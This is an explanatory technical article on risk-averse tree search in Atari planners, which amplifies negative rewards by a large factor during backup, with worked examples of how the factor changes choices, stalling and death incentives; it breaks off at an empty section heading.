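# Risk-averse tree search by amplifying negative rewards

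## How a tree-search planner chooses an action

Here, a planner is a program that chooses each action by looking ahead in a simulator or model. It tries out sequences of actions, records the rewards they bring, and passes those rewards back to the present to compare the available actions. Risk-averse tree search makes the planner cautious by multiplying every negative reward by a large factor on the way back. Bandres, Bonet and Geffner (2018), in *Planning with Pixels in (Almost) Real Time*, ran planners for Atari video games with this rule, and Dittadi, Drachmann and Bolander (2020), in *Planning from Pixels in Atari with Learned Symbolic Representations*, adopted it from them. The rule changes one step of the search, and its effect depends on how the other steps work.

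### States, rewards and returns

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the contents of a video game console's memory. An action is a move available in that state, such as pushing the joystick left. Given a state and an action, the simulator returns the next state and a reward, a number that is positive for a gain, negative for a loss and zero otherwise.

The Atari games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state and reward. But the planner does not know the rules beforehand. Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner point out in *Classical Planning with Simulators* that the games come with no compact description and no stated goal, so a planner learns what an action does only by trying it in the simulator.

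A path through several states collects several rewards, and the planner needs one number to compare paths by. That number is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards along the path:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 0.99² × 10, or about 9.8, to the return. Dittadi and colleagues used that value with four decisions per second of play, so a reward loses half its weight after about 17 seconds. Lipovetzky and colleagues used 0.995 and defended the discount as a reasonable heuristic for a planner that will look ahead again after its next move.

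### One planning cycle

The planner starts at the current state, which is the root of the tree. It applies an action in the simulator, records the resulting state and reward, and repeats this from the new state. Each state it reaches becomes a node and each action becomes a branch, so sequences that begin the same way share their first nodes. Each simulated sequence from the root is called a rollout.

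When time runs out, or during the search in some planners, the program passes rewards and values from deeper nodes to the nodes above them until every action at the root has a value. This step is called backup. The program then plays one action in the actual game, usually the one with the highest value, and starts a new search from the resulting state.

The planner is certain to play only the first action of the best plan. The later actions served to justify that choice, and the next search may discard them. Bandres and colleagues keep the part of the tree below the chosen action and reuse it in the next search, which saves calls to the simulator.

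### Max backup and mean backup

There are two common ways to give a node its value. In a max backup, the node takes the value of its best child, counting the reward for getting there:

V(n) = max over actions a of [ r(n, a) + γ V(nₐ) ]

where nₐ is the child that action a leads to. A node at the bottom of the tree has no children, so it gets zero or some estimate of what would follow. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) gives the general version, in which an action may lead to several next states and the formula averages over them before it takes the maximum. A deterministic simulator has one next state per action, so that average drops out.

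Expanding the formula level by level shows that the root's value is the return of the best path in the tree. Lipovetzky et al. and Bandres et al. both describe their planners as taking the first action of the best path found. This rule is therefore the same as choosing an action by max backup.

In a mean backup, the node takes the average return of all the rollouts that passed through it:

V(n) = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N

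where N is the number of those rollouts and each G is the return that one of them collected from n onwards. The program need not store the individual returns. In the version that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, set out in pseudocode, each node keeps only its average and its count. A new return R changes the average to (N × old average + R) / (N + 1), and the program then multiplies R by γ and hands it to the parent, which adds its own reward.

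An example tree has three nodes, a parent and two children, A and B, with nothing below them. Moving to A gives a reward of +10, moving to B gives a reward of −2, and the planner has made two rollouts through each.

| Backup | Calculation | Value of the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Max | larger of 10 and −2 | 10 |
| Mean | (10 + 10 − 2 − 2) / 4 | 4 |

Suppose the planner could also take another action with a value of 6, at the same depth as the parent. With max backup it chooses the parent, and with mean backup it chooses the other action. In a deterministic game the max is the better guide here, because nothing forces the planner to move to B once it reaches the parent. The mean also depends on how many rollouts go through A and B. With three through A and one through B, the mean would be 7, and the planner would choose the parent.

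*A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reports it as well known that the mean underestimates a node's true value and the maximum overestimates it, and that planners usually average when they have few simulations and take the maximum when they have many. The maximum overestimates because the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be one that chance has raised. Rewards read exactly from a deterministic simulator don't have this noise, but an estimate used at the bottom of the tree may.

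Some backups fall between the mean and the max. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* defines one that starts as an average and shifts towards the best move's value as simulations accumulate. The two Power-UCT papers use a power mean, which raises the children's values to a power p, averages them weighted by visit count, and takes the p-th root. For non-negative values, p = 1 gives the weighted mean and a very large p comes close to the max.

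A tree search can only back up rewards that it has reached. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* shows that if the planner stops at depth H and uses an estimate of the value from there on, the resulting error at the root is at most γ to the power H times the largest error in the estimate. With γ = 0.99 and a lookahead of 40 decisions, that factor is still 0.67. Discounting therefore does little to reduce the error from a shallow search, and much of the work on planners aims to search deeper in the same time.

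### Monte Carlo tree search and UCT

Monte Carlo tree search is the best-known family of planners that grow a tree from rollouts. Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, describe it as combining the precision of tree search with the generality of random sampling. Winands, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, divides each simulation into four steps: the program moves down the existing tree using a selection rule, plays on from there to get a result, adds one or more nodes, and passes the result back up the same path. After many simulations, it plays one move.

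The usual selection rule is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees, which comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. It treats the choice at each node like a choice among slot machines with unknown payouts, where a player has to divide his coins between the machine that has paid best so far and those he has barely tried. After trying every action once, the program goes to the child c of node n with the highest score:

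average return of c + C × √( ln N(n) / N(c) )

N is the number of visits and C is a constant that sets how much to explore. If the parent has had 100 visits, a child with 4 visits gets a bonus of about 1.07 × C and a child with 90 visits only 0.23 × C, so the search occasionally returns to children it has rarely visited. (The pseudocode in Bellemare and colleagues' paper swaps the two counts, apparently by mistake, since the bonus would then grow with each visit to the child.) Kocsis and Szepesvári proved the method consistent, meaning that its choice approaches the best one with enough simulations. Standard UCT uses the mean backup.

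### The Atari setting

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that uses an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, to turn the console's games into test problems for planning and learning programs. The reward at each step is typically the change in the game's score. Planning is possible because a program can save the emulator's state and restore it later. The planner saves the game, tries some actions, then restores the game and tries others, using an exact copy of the game it is playing as its simulator.

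Planning is hard even with a perfect simulator. The joystick allows 18 actions and the console shows 60 frames a second, so Bellemare and colleagues calculate that examining every possible sequence of actions for one second takes about 10⁷⁵ simulation steps. Their breadth-first planner, which explores every action at one depth before going deeper, searched about a third of a second ahead, far enough to collect a nearby reward or avoid an immediate death. UCT did much better. Compared with the breadth-first planner and the best learning and baseline programs, it had the top score in 45 of 55 games, but it took roughly 15 seconds to choose each action.

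Bandres and colleagues wanted their planner to run in close to real time. It chooses an action every 15 frames and holds it until the next decision, or four decisions per second of play. Real-time play would therefore allow a quarter of a second per decision. Their main experiments allow half a second, as do those of Dittadi and colleagues.

At the emulator's top speed in 2012, 6,000 frames a second, half a second is enough to simulate 200 steps of 15 frames each. A full tree only two decisions deep already has 342 nodes below the root. Faster machines help, but the tree grows eighteenfold with each further decision. The planner can therefore simulate only a small part of the tree and has to choose which part.

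### IW(1): keeping only what is new

IW(1), the simplest of the Iterated Width algorithms, uses novelty to guide its search. It describes each state by a list of true-or-false features. Lipovetzky and colleagues took these features from the console's memory, which has 128 bytes with up to 256 values each. Bandres and colleagues took them from the screen, so that the planner would use the same visual information as a human player. They divided the screen into 224 tiles and recorded which colours each tile contained. They then added features for pairs of colours at a given distance from each other, within one screen or across two successive screens, for a total of 20,598,848 features. Dittadi and colleagues replaced these with 4,500 features that a neural network had learned from screen images.

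IW(1) searches breadth-first, but keeps a newly generated state only if it makes some feature true that was false in every state generated before. Otherwise, it discards the state without exploring its successors.

Suppose there are three features, p, q and r, and only p is true at the root. The first action leads to a state with p and q, which the planner keeps because q is new. A second action leads to a state with q alone. The planner discards this state, even though the state itself is new, because q has already appeared. The search therefore misses any reward or loss that lies beyond a discarded state, but it never keeps more states than there are features, whereas a plain breadth-first tree grows exponentially with depth. In Lipovetzky and colleagues' experiments, the breadth-first planner reached about 20 frames ahead, while IW(1) normally reached 350 to 1,500.

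The game Freeway shows the difference. A chicken has to cross a ten-lane road, and the only reward comes on the far side. UCT, in the setup these experiments used, would have to move the chicken up at least 240 times to see any reward, and random play almost never does that; its average score was 0.4. IW(1) with memory features scored 31, about as well as a human player. (Rewards play no part in which states IW(1) keeps, so a long stretch without any does not put it off.)

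### Rollout IW(1)

IW(1) still searches level by level and finishes few levels on a short time budget. Bandres and colleagues found that, using screen features, it scored 25 in Freeway with 32 seconds per decision but only 0.6 with half a second.

Their remedy, Rollout IW(1), keeps the novelty test but explores by rollouts, each of which goes as deep as it can before the next one starts. This creates a complication. A rollout may first meet a feature by a long detour, and a later rollout may then find a short way to it. If "new" simply meant "not seen before", the planner would throw the short way out. So Rollout IW(1) keeps a table with the smallest depth at which it has seen each feature, and works as follows:

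1. Start at the root and pick a random action, avoiding branches already marked as solved.
2. If the action leads to a node that is new to the tree, go on only if some feature is true there at a smaller depth than the table shows, and update the table.
3. If the node is already in the tree, go on only if it still holds the record for some feature, that is, if no other rollout has since found a shorter way to all of its features.
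4. Otherwise end the rollout and mark the node as solved. A node also becomes solved once all its children are. Then return to the root.

The search stops when the root is solved or time runs out, and the planner plays the first action of the best-scoring sequence. Because every rollout can go deep, the planner has distant rewards to compare even after a fraction of a second.

Bandres and colleagues proved that Rollout IW(1), if run to completion, reaches the same class of goals as IW(1). They also concede that it does more work and cannot compete when both finish. In Freeway, Rollout IW(1) scored 2.8 with half a second per decision, which is poor but better than IW(1)'s 0.6. With 32 seconds, it scored 12.6, only half of IW(1)'s score. Half a second per decision clearly favours rollouts across the 49 games that have a human score for comparison. Rollout IW(1) matched the human player in 19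 of them and IW(1) in 7, both without amplifying losses.

### What economists mean by risk aversion

The term "risk-averse" in the name of these planners comes from economics. A risk-averse person prefers a sure outcome to a gamble whose average is equal or higher. For example, they might take a sure 40 dollars over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, which is worth 50 dollars on average. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average, so they would not accept less than 50 dollars in place of the gamble.

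The standard account explains this by utility, a measure of how much an amount of money is worth to the person. Utility rises more and more slowly as the amount grows. If utility is the square root of the amount, the gamble's average utility is half of 10, or 5, which is also the utility of a certain 25 dollars.

This definition of risk aversion applies only to gambles, and a deterministic simulator has none. Each path in the tree has one certain return, and people prefer a larger certain sum to a smaller one however risk-averse they are. Applying a utility function to an Atari planner's total return would therefore not change how it ranks the paths it has found. Amplifying negative rewards can change the ranking because it changes individual rewards before the planner adds them up.

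## How negative rewards are amplified during backup

A risk-averse planner searches the tree in the usual way, but it changes the rewards before adding them up. If r is the reward that the simulator returned for a step, the planner replaces it with r′:

r′ = r, if r is zero or more

r′ = αr, if r is negative

The number α (alpha) is the amplification factor. With a max backup, the value of a node is then

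V(n) = max over actions a of [ r′(n, a) + γ V(nₐ) ]

which is the earlier formula with r′ in place of r. The Atari planners used α = 50,000, so losing one point cancels out a gain of 50,000 points at the same depth.

The planner applies α to each reward separately, before adding them up. Suppose a path has rewards of +10 and then −1. Its total is positive, so a planner that amplified only negative totals would leave it unchanged. Amplifying each reward separately turns the −1 into −50,000, which the +10 no longer offsets.

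The planner also applies α only once to each loss. In the formula, α multiplies a loss at the branch where it occurs, and from there on only the discount factor changes it. Dittadi and colleagues write that they multiply negative rewards "when they are propagated up the tree", which a reader could take to mean at every level. That would multiply a loss by another 50,000 for each step of depth, making distant losses count for far more than near ones.

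### A worked example

Take a tree with two paths of three steps each, with γ = 0.99 and α = 50,000. Path A pays +5, +5 and −1. Path B pays 0, +5 and 0. Without amplification, the returns are:

A: 5 + 0.99 × 5 − 0.99² × 1 = 8.97

B: 0 + 0.99 × 5 + 0 = 4.95

The planner chooses A. With amplification, the last reward on path A becomes −50,000:

A: 5 + 0.99 × 5 − 0.99² × 50,000 = −48,995.05

B: 0 + 0.99 × 5 + 0 = 4.95

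Now it chooses B. The table shows the same calculation as a backup, starting at the bottom of the tree.

| Value of the node | Path A, raw | Path A, amplified | Path B, raw or amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the third step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the second step | −1 | −50,000 | 0 |
| After the first step | 5 − 0.99 = 4.01 | 5 − 49,500 = −49,495 | 5 |
| At the root | 5 + 3.97 = 8.97 | 5 − 49,000.05 = −48,995.05 | 4.95 |

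Path A would have added 9 points to the game score and path B adds 5, so the planner scores 4 fewer points by avoiding the one-point loss.

Suppose the planner has also tried another action after the second +5 on path A, and that action gives a reward of 0. The max backup takes the better child, so the node after the second step has a value of 0 instead of −50,000. The first action of path A then has a value of 9.95, and the planner chooses it. With a max backup, an amplified loss rules out an action only if every explored continuation of that action leads to a loss.

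However, the planner may not have explored the harmless continuation. If its rollouts tried only the losing action, A still has a value of −48,995, even though a safe move exists. In the raw planner, the same omission would lower A's value by less than one point, from 9.95 to 8.97, and the planner would still choose A. Amplification therefore makes the choice much more sensitive to which actions the search had time to try.

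Multiplying negative rewards by 50,000 can change the decision only when the tree contains both positive and negative rewards. It has nothing to act on if there are no negative rewards, and if there are no positive ones, it scales every return by the same factor, which preserves their order.

### Where the change sits in the program

The following pseudocode shows a complete player. It includes the death penalty, an extra negative reward for losing a life, which Bandres and colleagues used in addition to multiplying negative rewards.

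```
play(game):
    score = 0
    while the game is not over:
        tree = search(game.state)       # simulator only
        a = action at the root with the highest
                amplify(reward, life_lost) + γ × value(child)
        r = game.step(a)                # the actual move
        score = score + r               # raw reward, no α and no γ
    return score

value(node):
    if node has no explored children:
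        return 0
    return max over explored children c of
                amplify(c.reward, c.life_lost) + γ × value(c)

amplify(r, life_lost):
    if r < 0:
        r = α × r
    if life_lost:
        r = r − 10 × α                  # death penalty
    return r
```

Setting α to 1 and removing the death penalty restores the ordinary planner. The search, simulator and game stay the same.

The program calls `amplify` only to compare actions. When it makes an actual move, it adds the game's own reward to the score. *Is Policy Learning Overrated?* (Ayton and Asai, 2021), which tests a later planner in the same risk-averse setting, reports scores as plain sums of rewards, without discounting. If the planner had to play path A because it had nothing better, the reported score would go up by 9. Readers can therefore compare the scores of risk-averse and ordinary planners directly, but the values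 inside a risk-averse planner are no use as forecasts of the score.

### Why Bandres and colleagues introduced it

Bandres and colleagues justify the amplification by pointing to how Atari games score the loss of a life. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, missing the ball loses a life but no points. In Space Invaders, by their account, losing a life subtracts 1 point, while shooting an alien earns 5 or more. A planner that considers only the score may therefore lose lives needlessly. For example, it will choose to shoot an alien and get killed for a net 4 points over staying safe for 0.

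This is a bad trade because a life is worth all the points the player could still have scored with it, most of which lie beyond the end of the tree. A planner that searched to the end of the game without discounting would count those points and wouldn't need a special rule. The planners here search only a short way ahead, so the tree may contain the alien's 5 points but none of the points the lost life would have earned later. The large factor is a crude way to account for those missing points.

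Multiplying negative rewards has no effect in Breakout, where the score never goes down. If the ball is falling and no brick is within reach of the search, moving towards the ball and moving away from it both return 0. Multiplying by 50,000 leaves both at 0, so the planner has no basis for choosing the move that saves a life. Bandres and colleagues therefore add a death penalty of −10α, or −500,000, which the planner applies when it observes the loss of a life. This penalty is the only part of the transformation that has any effect in Breakout, so apart from chance it must account for the whole difference there between the plain planner's 36 points and the risk-averse planner's 336 with 32 seconds per decision.

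In Space Invaders, both the amplification and the death penalty could apply to a lost life. If the planner adds them, as in the pseudocode, it subtracts 50,000 for the amplified point plus 500,000 for the death. If the death penalty replaces the game's own reward, the planner subtracts only 500,000. Bandres and colleagues don't specify which, but the difference would rarely change a decision, because either amount is far larger than any gain the planner is likely to find in a few seconds of play.

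The death penalty also ranks losses, because it treats losing a life as equal to losing 10 points at the same depth. The planner will therefore lose 3 points to avoid a death, but it will accept a death to avoid losing 20 points, assuming the death itself doesn't reduce the score. Whether this is sensible depends on what 20 points are worth in the game, which the rule doesn't take into account.

The rule makes the planner give up almost any gain to avoid a negative reward, whatever caused it. In Pong, a player gets +1 for winning a point and −1 when the opponent wins one. This scoring is already balanced and the player can't die, so the original complaint that the game penalizes losses too lightly doesn't apply. With α = 50,000, the planner still weights a point for the opponent 50,000 times as heavily as one of its own. This may do little harm in Pong, since a player also has to keep returning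 the ball to win points.

Bandres and colleagues call the transformation a form of "reward shaping", which means changing the rewards a program receives in order to steer its behaviour. They consider it fair when comparing with human players but less fair when comparing with learning programs, so they report results with and without it. They don't explain why, but presumably a human player already knows that losing a life is bad, while a learning program has to work that out from the score.

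They don't apply this to their own comparison with learning programs, which covers DQN, a well-known neural network program that learned to play from screen images, and a simpler learning program. The table for that comparison uses the planner with risk aversion and a further improvement called subscoring. The plain planner's scores are in a separate table without the learning programs, so readers have to combine the two tables to make the fairer comparison. Ayton and Asai also ran their planner in the risk-averse setting and compared it with published scores for DQN and EfficientZero, a later learning program that needs much less practice. Some of the planners' advantage in such comparisons may come from being set to avoid dying.

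### Whether amplification changes the search

In Rollout IW(1), amplification affects only the choice at the end of each search. The rollouts and the novelty test ignore rewards, so the planner would grow the same tree from a given state with or without amplified losses. (Over a whole game the trees do differ, because the planner makes different moves and so searches from different states.)

Subscoring makes the novelty test depend on rewards. The planner keeps a separate record of the features it has seen for each band of accumulated score. Each band above 1 point covers a doubling, such as 8 to 16 points. A state with familiar features can still count as new if the planner reached it with a much higher score than before. All paths with a total of zero or less share a single record.

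Bandres and colleagues don't specify whether the bands use raw or amplified rewards. Path A from the example has a raw total of 9, which puts it in the band from 8 to 16. If the planner adds up amplified rewards, the total is −49,990, and the path goes into the same record as all the paths that haven't scored. The planner has probably already seen many of the same features there, so it would be more likely to end the rollout. Amplification would then also reduce how much the planner explores after a loss.

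Olive, the planner Ayton and Asai built, uses earlier returns to decide where to search next. For each action at each node, it stores the average and variance of the returns so far, and uses them to sample a plausible return. About half the time it follows the action with the highest sample, and otherwise it follows a different one. Their pseudocode computes the stored statistics and the final choice from the same rewards, so amplified losses would affect both.

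A single loss then dominates the average. If nine rollouts return 5 each and one returns −49,000, the average is −4,895.5. The variance is also huge, so the next draw for that action could be very low or very high, and the nine good results barely affect the draw. The amplified loss influences both which parts of the tree Olive explores and which action it finally takes.

### Details that affect the result

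Dittadi and colleagues write that they use risk aversion as described in the 2018 paper, but they explain only the multiplication, and their table of settings lists α = 50,000 and no death penalty. They may have left the penalty out, or they may have used it and considered the reference to the earlier paper sufficient. It's unclear from the paper which they did, but their public code, in the GitHub repository fred5577/VAE-IW, would show it.

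Whether a death penalty was used matters most in games like Breakout that never take points away. In these games, the RA variant of a planner differs from the ordinary planner only if there is a death penalty. Without one, any difference between their scores comes from chance or from the speed of the computer. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results, or to explain why risk aversion helped in one game and not in another, needs to know whether the penalty was used.

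The two sets of experiments also use different discount factors, but this matters much less. Ayton and Asai report that the 2018 planner used 0.995 instead of 0.99. With 0.995, the amplified value of path A would be about −49,491 instead of −48,995, and the planner would still choose B.

Another detail is how the program combines rewards within a single action, since points can come and go during its 15 frames. Suppose the player shoots an alien for 5 points and also loses 1 point within the same quarter of a second. The result depends on the order of two operations:

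| Order | Calculation | Reward used by the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Add the frames, then amplify | 5 − 1 = 4, which is positive | 4 |
| Amplify each frame, then add | 5 − 50,000 | −49,995 |

If the program sums the rewards from an action's frames before amplifying negative rewards, a gain in one frame can offset a loss in another, so the loss is not amplified. None of the three papers states the order in its method description. Bandres and colleagues define one reward per decision, and Ayton and Asai treat a 15-frame action as one simulator call with one reward. Both descriptions suggest that the program sums first, but this is an inference from the notation.

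The death penalty would prevent part of this problem because it depends on whether the player lost a life, not on whether the total reward is negative. It would apply to the death in the example even if the program had already reduced the reward to +4. If Dittadi and colleagues used multiplication alone and added the rewards from each frame first, their planner would treat that death as a gain of 4 points.

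A planner can also miss a loss when it compares whole rollouts instead of backing up values through the nodes. In Ayton and Asai's pseudocode, the planner plays the first action of the rollout with the highest return. If a rollout stops at a state that is no longer novel, any reward after that state counts as 0.

Suppose one rollout follows path A to the end and returns −48,995. Other rollouts then find shorter paths to all the features of the state after the second +5, so that state is no longer novel. The next rollout along path A stops there and returns 5 + 4.95 = 9.95. The pseudocode, taken literally, keeps the higher of the two returns, so the planner chooses path A even though an earlier rollout reached the loss at the end. Without amplification, the same error would change the value of A only from 8.97 to 9.95. Backing up through the nodes avoids the error, because the child with the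 loss is still in the tree and the value of the state after the second +5 remains −50,000 until the planner finds a better continuation.

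## How the size of the factor changes the agent's choices

In a deterministic tree, α sets how many points the planner must gain on a path to accept losing one point there. At α = 1, a gain of one point is enough, but the Atari planners set α to 50,000. Some effects of such a high value are what one would expect of a cautious player, while others are odd and can be found with simple arithmetic.

### The switching point

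Split the rewards on a path into gains and losses. Let G be the discounted sum of the positive rewards, and let L be the discounted sum of the sizes of the negative ones, so that L is never below zero. (Earlier, G stood for the whole return; from here on it means the gains alone.) A death adds 10 points to L before discounting, because the death penalty is 10α. The value of the path is then

V = G − αL

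The planner prefers path A to path B when G_A − αL_A is greater than G_B − αL_B. If A is the path with the larger losses, this is the same as saying that α lies below

α* = (G_A − G_B) / (L_A − L_B)

This is the switching point. Below it the planner takes A, and above it the planner takes B.

In the worked tree of the previous section, path A (+5, +5, −1) has G = 9.95 and L = 0.98, and path B (0, +5, 0) has G = 4.95 and L = 0. The agent switches from A to B when the factor exceeds 5 / 0.9801, or about 5.1, so a factor of 6 would have produced the same choice as 50,000.

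If two paths have equal losses, α does not affect the comparison. This includes every case where the search finds no losses in the tree, since L is then zero on all paths. If path A loses more than path B and also gains less, α* is negative and the agent prefers B at any factor. So α can change the agent's choice only when one path both loses more and gains more than the other.

Adding two more paths to the tree shows what happens as the factor rises:

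| Path | Rewards | G | L | Factors at which the planner chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | +14, −3, 0 | 14 | 2.97 | below 2.04 |
| D | +11, −2, 0 | 11 | 1.98 | none |
| A | +5, +5, −1 | 9.95 | 0.98 | 2.04 to 5.10 |
| B | 0, +5, 0 | 4.95 | 0 | above 5.10 |

The planner moves down the table and never back up. To see why, suppose A is best at some factor α and B is best at a larger factor α′. Then

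G_A − αL_A ≥ G_B − αL_B

G_B − α′L_B ≥ G_A − α′L_A

Adding the two lines gives (α′ − α)(L_A − L_B) ≥ 0, so L_A is at least as large as L_B. Within a single search tree, a larger factor therefore never increases the losses or the gains on the chosen path. This may not hold over a whole game, because a planner that avoids losing one point now may later lose five points that lay beyond the end of its tree.

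No factor α selects path D, even though it is a reasonable compromise that loses less than C and gains more than A. Moving from A to D adds about 1.05 points of gain per point of extra loss, while moving from D to C adds about 3.03. Any α that makes the planner prefer D to A also makes it prefer C to D. Tuning α therefore can't produce every sensible balance between gains and losses.

### Losses first, gains second

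For any finite tree, a large enough factor makes the planner minimize the loss L first and use the gain G only to break ties. The factor has to exceed the largest difference in gain between paths divided by the smallest non-zero difference in loss.

In many trees, a factor far below 50,000 is enough to make the agent put avoiding losses ahead of gaining points. If a tree in Space Invaders offers at most 100 points, and the losing paths lose one point more than the safe ones, any α above about 100 has this effect. With the death penalty, a much smaller factor would do. Neither Bandres and colleagues nor Dittadi and colleagues report results for any factor between 1 and 50,000. By this arithmetic, a broad range of large factors would lead to much the same play.

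The effect is weaker for losses further in the future. A one-point loss 100 decisions ahead, or 25 seconds of play, counts as much as an immediate gain of 50,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 18,300 points. In most games, that is still more than enough to outweigh the gains available.

The smallest difference in losses is the harder part of the condition. L is a discounted sum, so losing the same point at different times gives slightly different values of L. Losing it on step 10 instead of step 11 changes L by 0.0091, which becomes 457 points when multiplied by α = 50,000. A planner with this α will therefore give up almost any gain to avoid losing a point, but a gain of 500 can be enough for it to choose a path that loses the point a step earlier.

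The factor also has no effect on choices between losses. Suppose the planner can lose 1 point now or 2 points later, with no gains either way. Both losses are multiplied by the same α, so it cancels and the choice depends only on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the planner takes the smaller loss now if the larger one is up to 68 steps away, and otherwise puts it off. Raising α from 1 to 50,000 does not change this cutoff, so the planner still accepts a large late loss to avoid a small early one.

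### Stalling

Suppose every path the planner has explored ends in death, some on step 10 and others on step 11. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty is 500,000 × 0.99⁹, or 456,759, for a death on step 10 and 452,191 for one on step 11. The planner will therefore give up almost 4,570 points of immediate gain to live one step longer, which is a quarter of a second. This sacrifice is more than twice the 1,652 points that the human player in Bandres and colleagues' comparison scored in an entire game of Space Invaders.

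An ordinary planner has the same preference, but a much weaker one. If the penalty for death is 1 point, the delay is worth only 0.009 points, so the reward for shooting a single alien outweighs it. Amplifying the penalty makes the delay the main consideration instead of a tie-breaker.

Stalling is sometimes useful, because "unavoidable" here only means that the search has found no escape, and the next search, a quarter of a second later, may find one. A cornered player keeps that chance by staying alive instead of grabbing five points and dying. If death really is coming, though, the risk-averse planner spends the last seconds of the game delaying it as long as possible and gives up points within reach that the ordinary planner would collect.

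Delaying a death raises a path's value far more if it pushes the death out of the tree altogether, because the entire penalty then disappears from the calculation. The planner can't distinguish a path on which the player survives from one on which the search stopped just before the death. A rollout that the novelty test cuts off at step 8 contains no loss, so it will score higher than one that continues to step 11 and finds a loss. With a large α, the planner therefore tends to favour the parts of the tree it has explored least whenever the better-explored parts contain a loss.

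### Refusing a small sacrifice

Suppose the player loses 1 point for opening a door and collects 1,000 points in the room behind it on the next step. The path through the door has G = 990 and L = 1, so the player prefers standing still, which is worth 0, once α exceeds 990. At α = 50,000 the path is worth 990 − 50,000 = −49,010, so the player stays outside.

The planner would open the door only if the room held more than 50,505 points, or more than 61,132 if the player needed twenty steps after the door to reach them. If progress in a game requires losing points at the start, this planner may never begin to play it properly, even if it would later gain far more than it lost.

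The planner accepts sacrifices that prevent larger losses. It will give up a point immediately to avoid a death ten steps later, because both are losses and the death is much the larger one. It won't accept a loss in exchange for a gain. Chess players make both kinds of sacrifice, and most games with a score that can go down probably reward both at some point.

### Dying to stop the losses

Suppose that each step costs 1 point whatever the player does, and that dying ends the game. Dying at once costs 500,000. Living through n more steps costs

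50,000 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = 50,000 × (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is about 478,100 for ten steps and 523,300 for eleven. If the planner's search reaches eleven or more steps that each lose a point, it chooses to die immediately. The threshold is also eleven with γ = 0.995, the value that Ayton and Asai give for the 2018 planner. It rises to twelve if the fatal step also loses a point and the program adds the two amounts.

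The size of α does not affect this incentive. It multiplies both the death penalty and the losses that death would avoid, so it cancels out, and a planner with α = 1 and a death penalty of −10 would do the same. The incentive exists because a death counts as only ten lost points, while an endless run of one-point losses has a discounted total of 1 / (1 − γ) = 100 points. A death penalty of 100α or more would remove it. With the penalty at 10α, death can be the better choice only if the steady loss averages more than a tenth of a point per step.

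Searching further ahead leads to a worse choice here. A planner that searches eight steps ahead calculates a loss of about 386,300 for staying alive, which is less than the penalty, so it keeps playing. If the same planner has time to search eleven steps ahead, it ends the game.

The calculation applies only to a player's last life. If the player returns to the board after losing a life, the penalties continue and dying gains nothing. Few Atari games steadily penalize the player for staying alive. Skiing seems to come closest, since every planner that Bandres and colleagues ran on it scored between -16,600 and -15,200. Steady penalties are common outside Atari, where designers often subtract a point per step to make a program reach a goal quickly.

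### Where zero lies

The door and penalized-step examples both depend on which rewards are negative, and that depends partly on where the designer sets zero. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policies (rules that give an action for each state) are best. An ordinary planner would therefore make the same choices if all rewards were multiplied by 50,000, but multiplying only the negative ones can change its choices, so the position of zero matters.

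Take the worked tree again and add the same constant to every reward. Both paths have three steps, so an ordinary planner sees both returns move by the same amount and prefers A throughout, by 4.02 points. The risk-averse planner changes its mind twice:

| Added to every reward | Path A | Path B | Amplified value of A | Amplified value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 6, 6, 0 | 1, 6, 1 | 11.94 | 7.92 | A |
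| 0 | 5, 5, −1 | 0, 5, 0 | −48,995.05 | 4.95 | B |
| −1 | 4, 4, −2 | −1, 4, −1 | −98,002.04 | −99,001.04 | A |

Adding 1 to every reward leaves none negative, so there is nothing to amplify. With 1 subtracted, path B has two losses, one of them on the first step, and path A now looks safer. The differences between the rewards are the same in all three rows.

Atari games have a natural zero because the reward is the change in score, so zero means the score didn't change. Other tasks don't always have one. For example, a designer could give a delivery robot 0 for standing still and 1 for moving, or −1 for standing still and 0 for moving, usually without much thought. Amplification makes this choice important because it multiplies the −1 but leaves the 0 and 1 unchanged.

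If the agent can die, the position of zero on the reward scale affects its choices even without amplification. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIμ, an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and maximises its expected reward. They define death as the end of all observations and rewards, and prove that this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, since some future with a positive reward is available. If the same rewards are shifted to lie between −1 and 0, every future in which the agent survives has negative value, so it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available.

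The Atari planner with a death penalty is less extreme than AIμ. Its penalty for dying is 10α, so it will accept up to ten steps that each lose a point before it prefers death, whereas AIμ won't accept any. Without the penalty, the end of the game is worth 0 to the planner too, and it prefers dying immediately to taking a single step that loses a point.

### Grouping gains with losses

As the previous section showed, the planner does not amplify a loss when the program adds it to a larger gain from the same action. How long an action lasts therefore affects which losses the planner amplifies.

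If each action in the worked tree lasted long enough for the second +5 and the −1 on path A to fall within one step, path A's rewards would be +5 and +4. Its value would then be 5 + 0.99 × 4 = 8.96, and the planner would choose it over path B, even though the game had not changed.

Merging a gain and a loss into one reward always raises the amplified value, while merging two gains or two losses makes no difference apart from discounting. Longer actions can therefore let gains offset losses before the losses are amplified. Anyone who shortens the interval between decisions to make the planner react faster may also make it more risk-averse, and might attribute the change in its play to the wrong cause.

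With ordinary returns (α = 1), splitting a reward of +4 into +5 and −1 changes the total only slightly, because of the discount.

### Potential-based shaping

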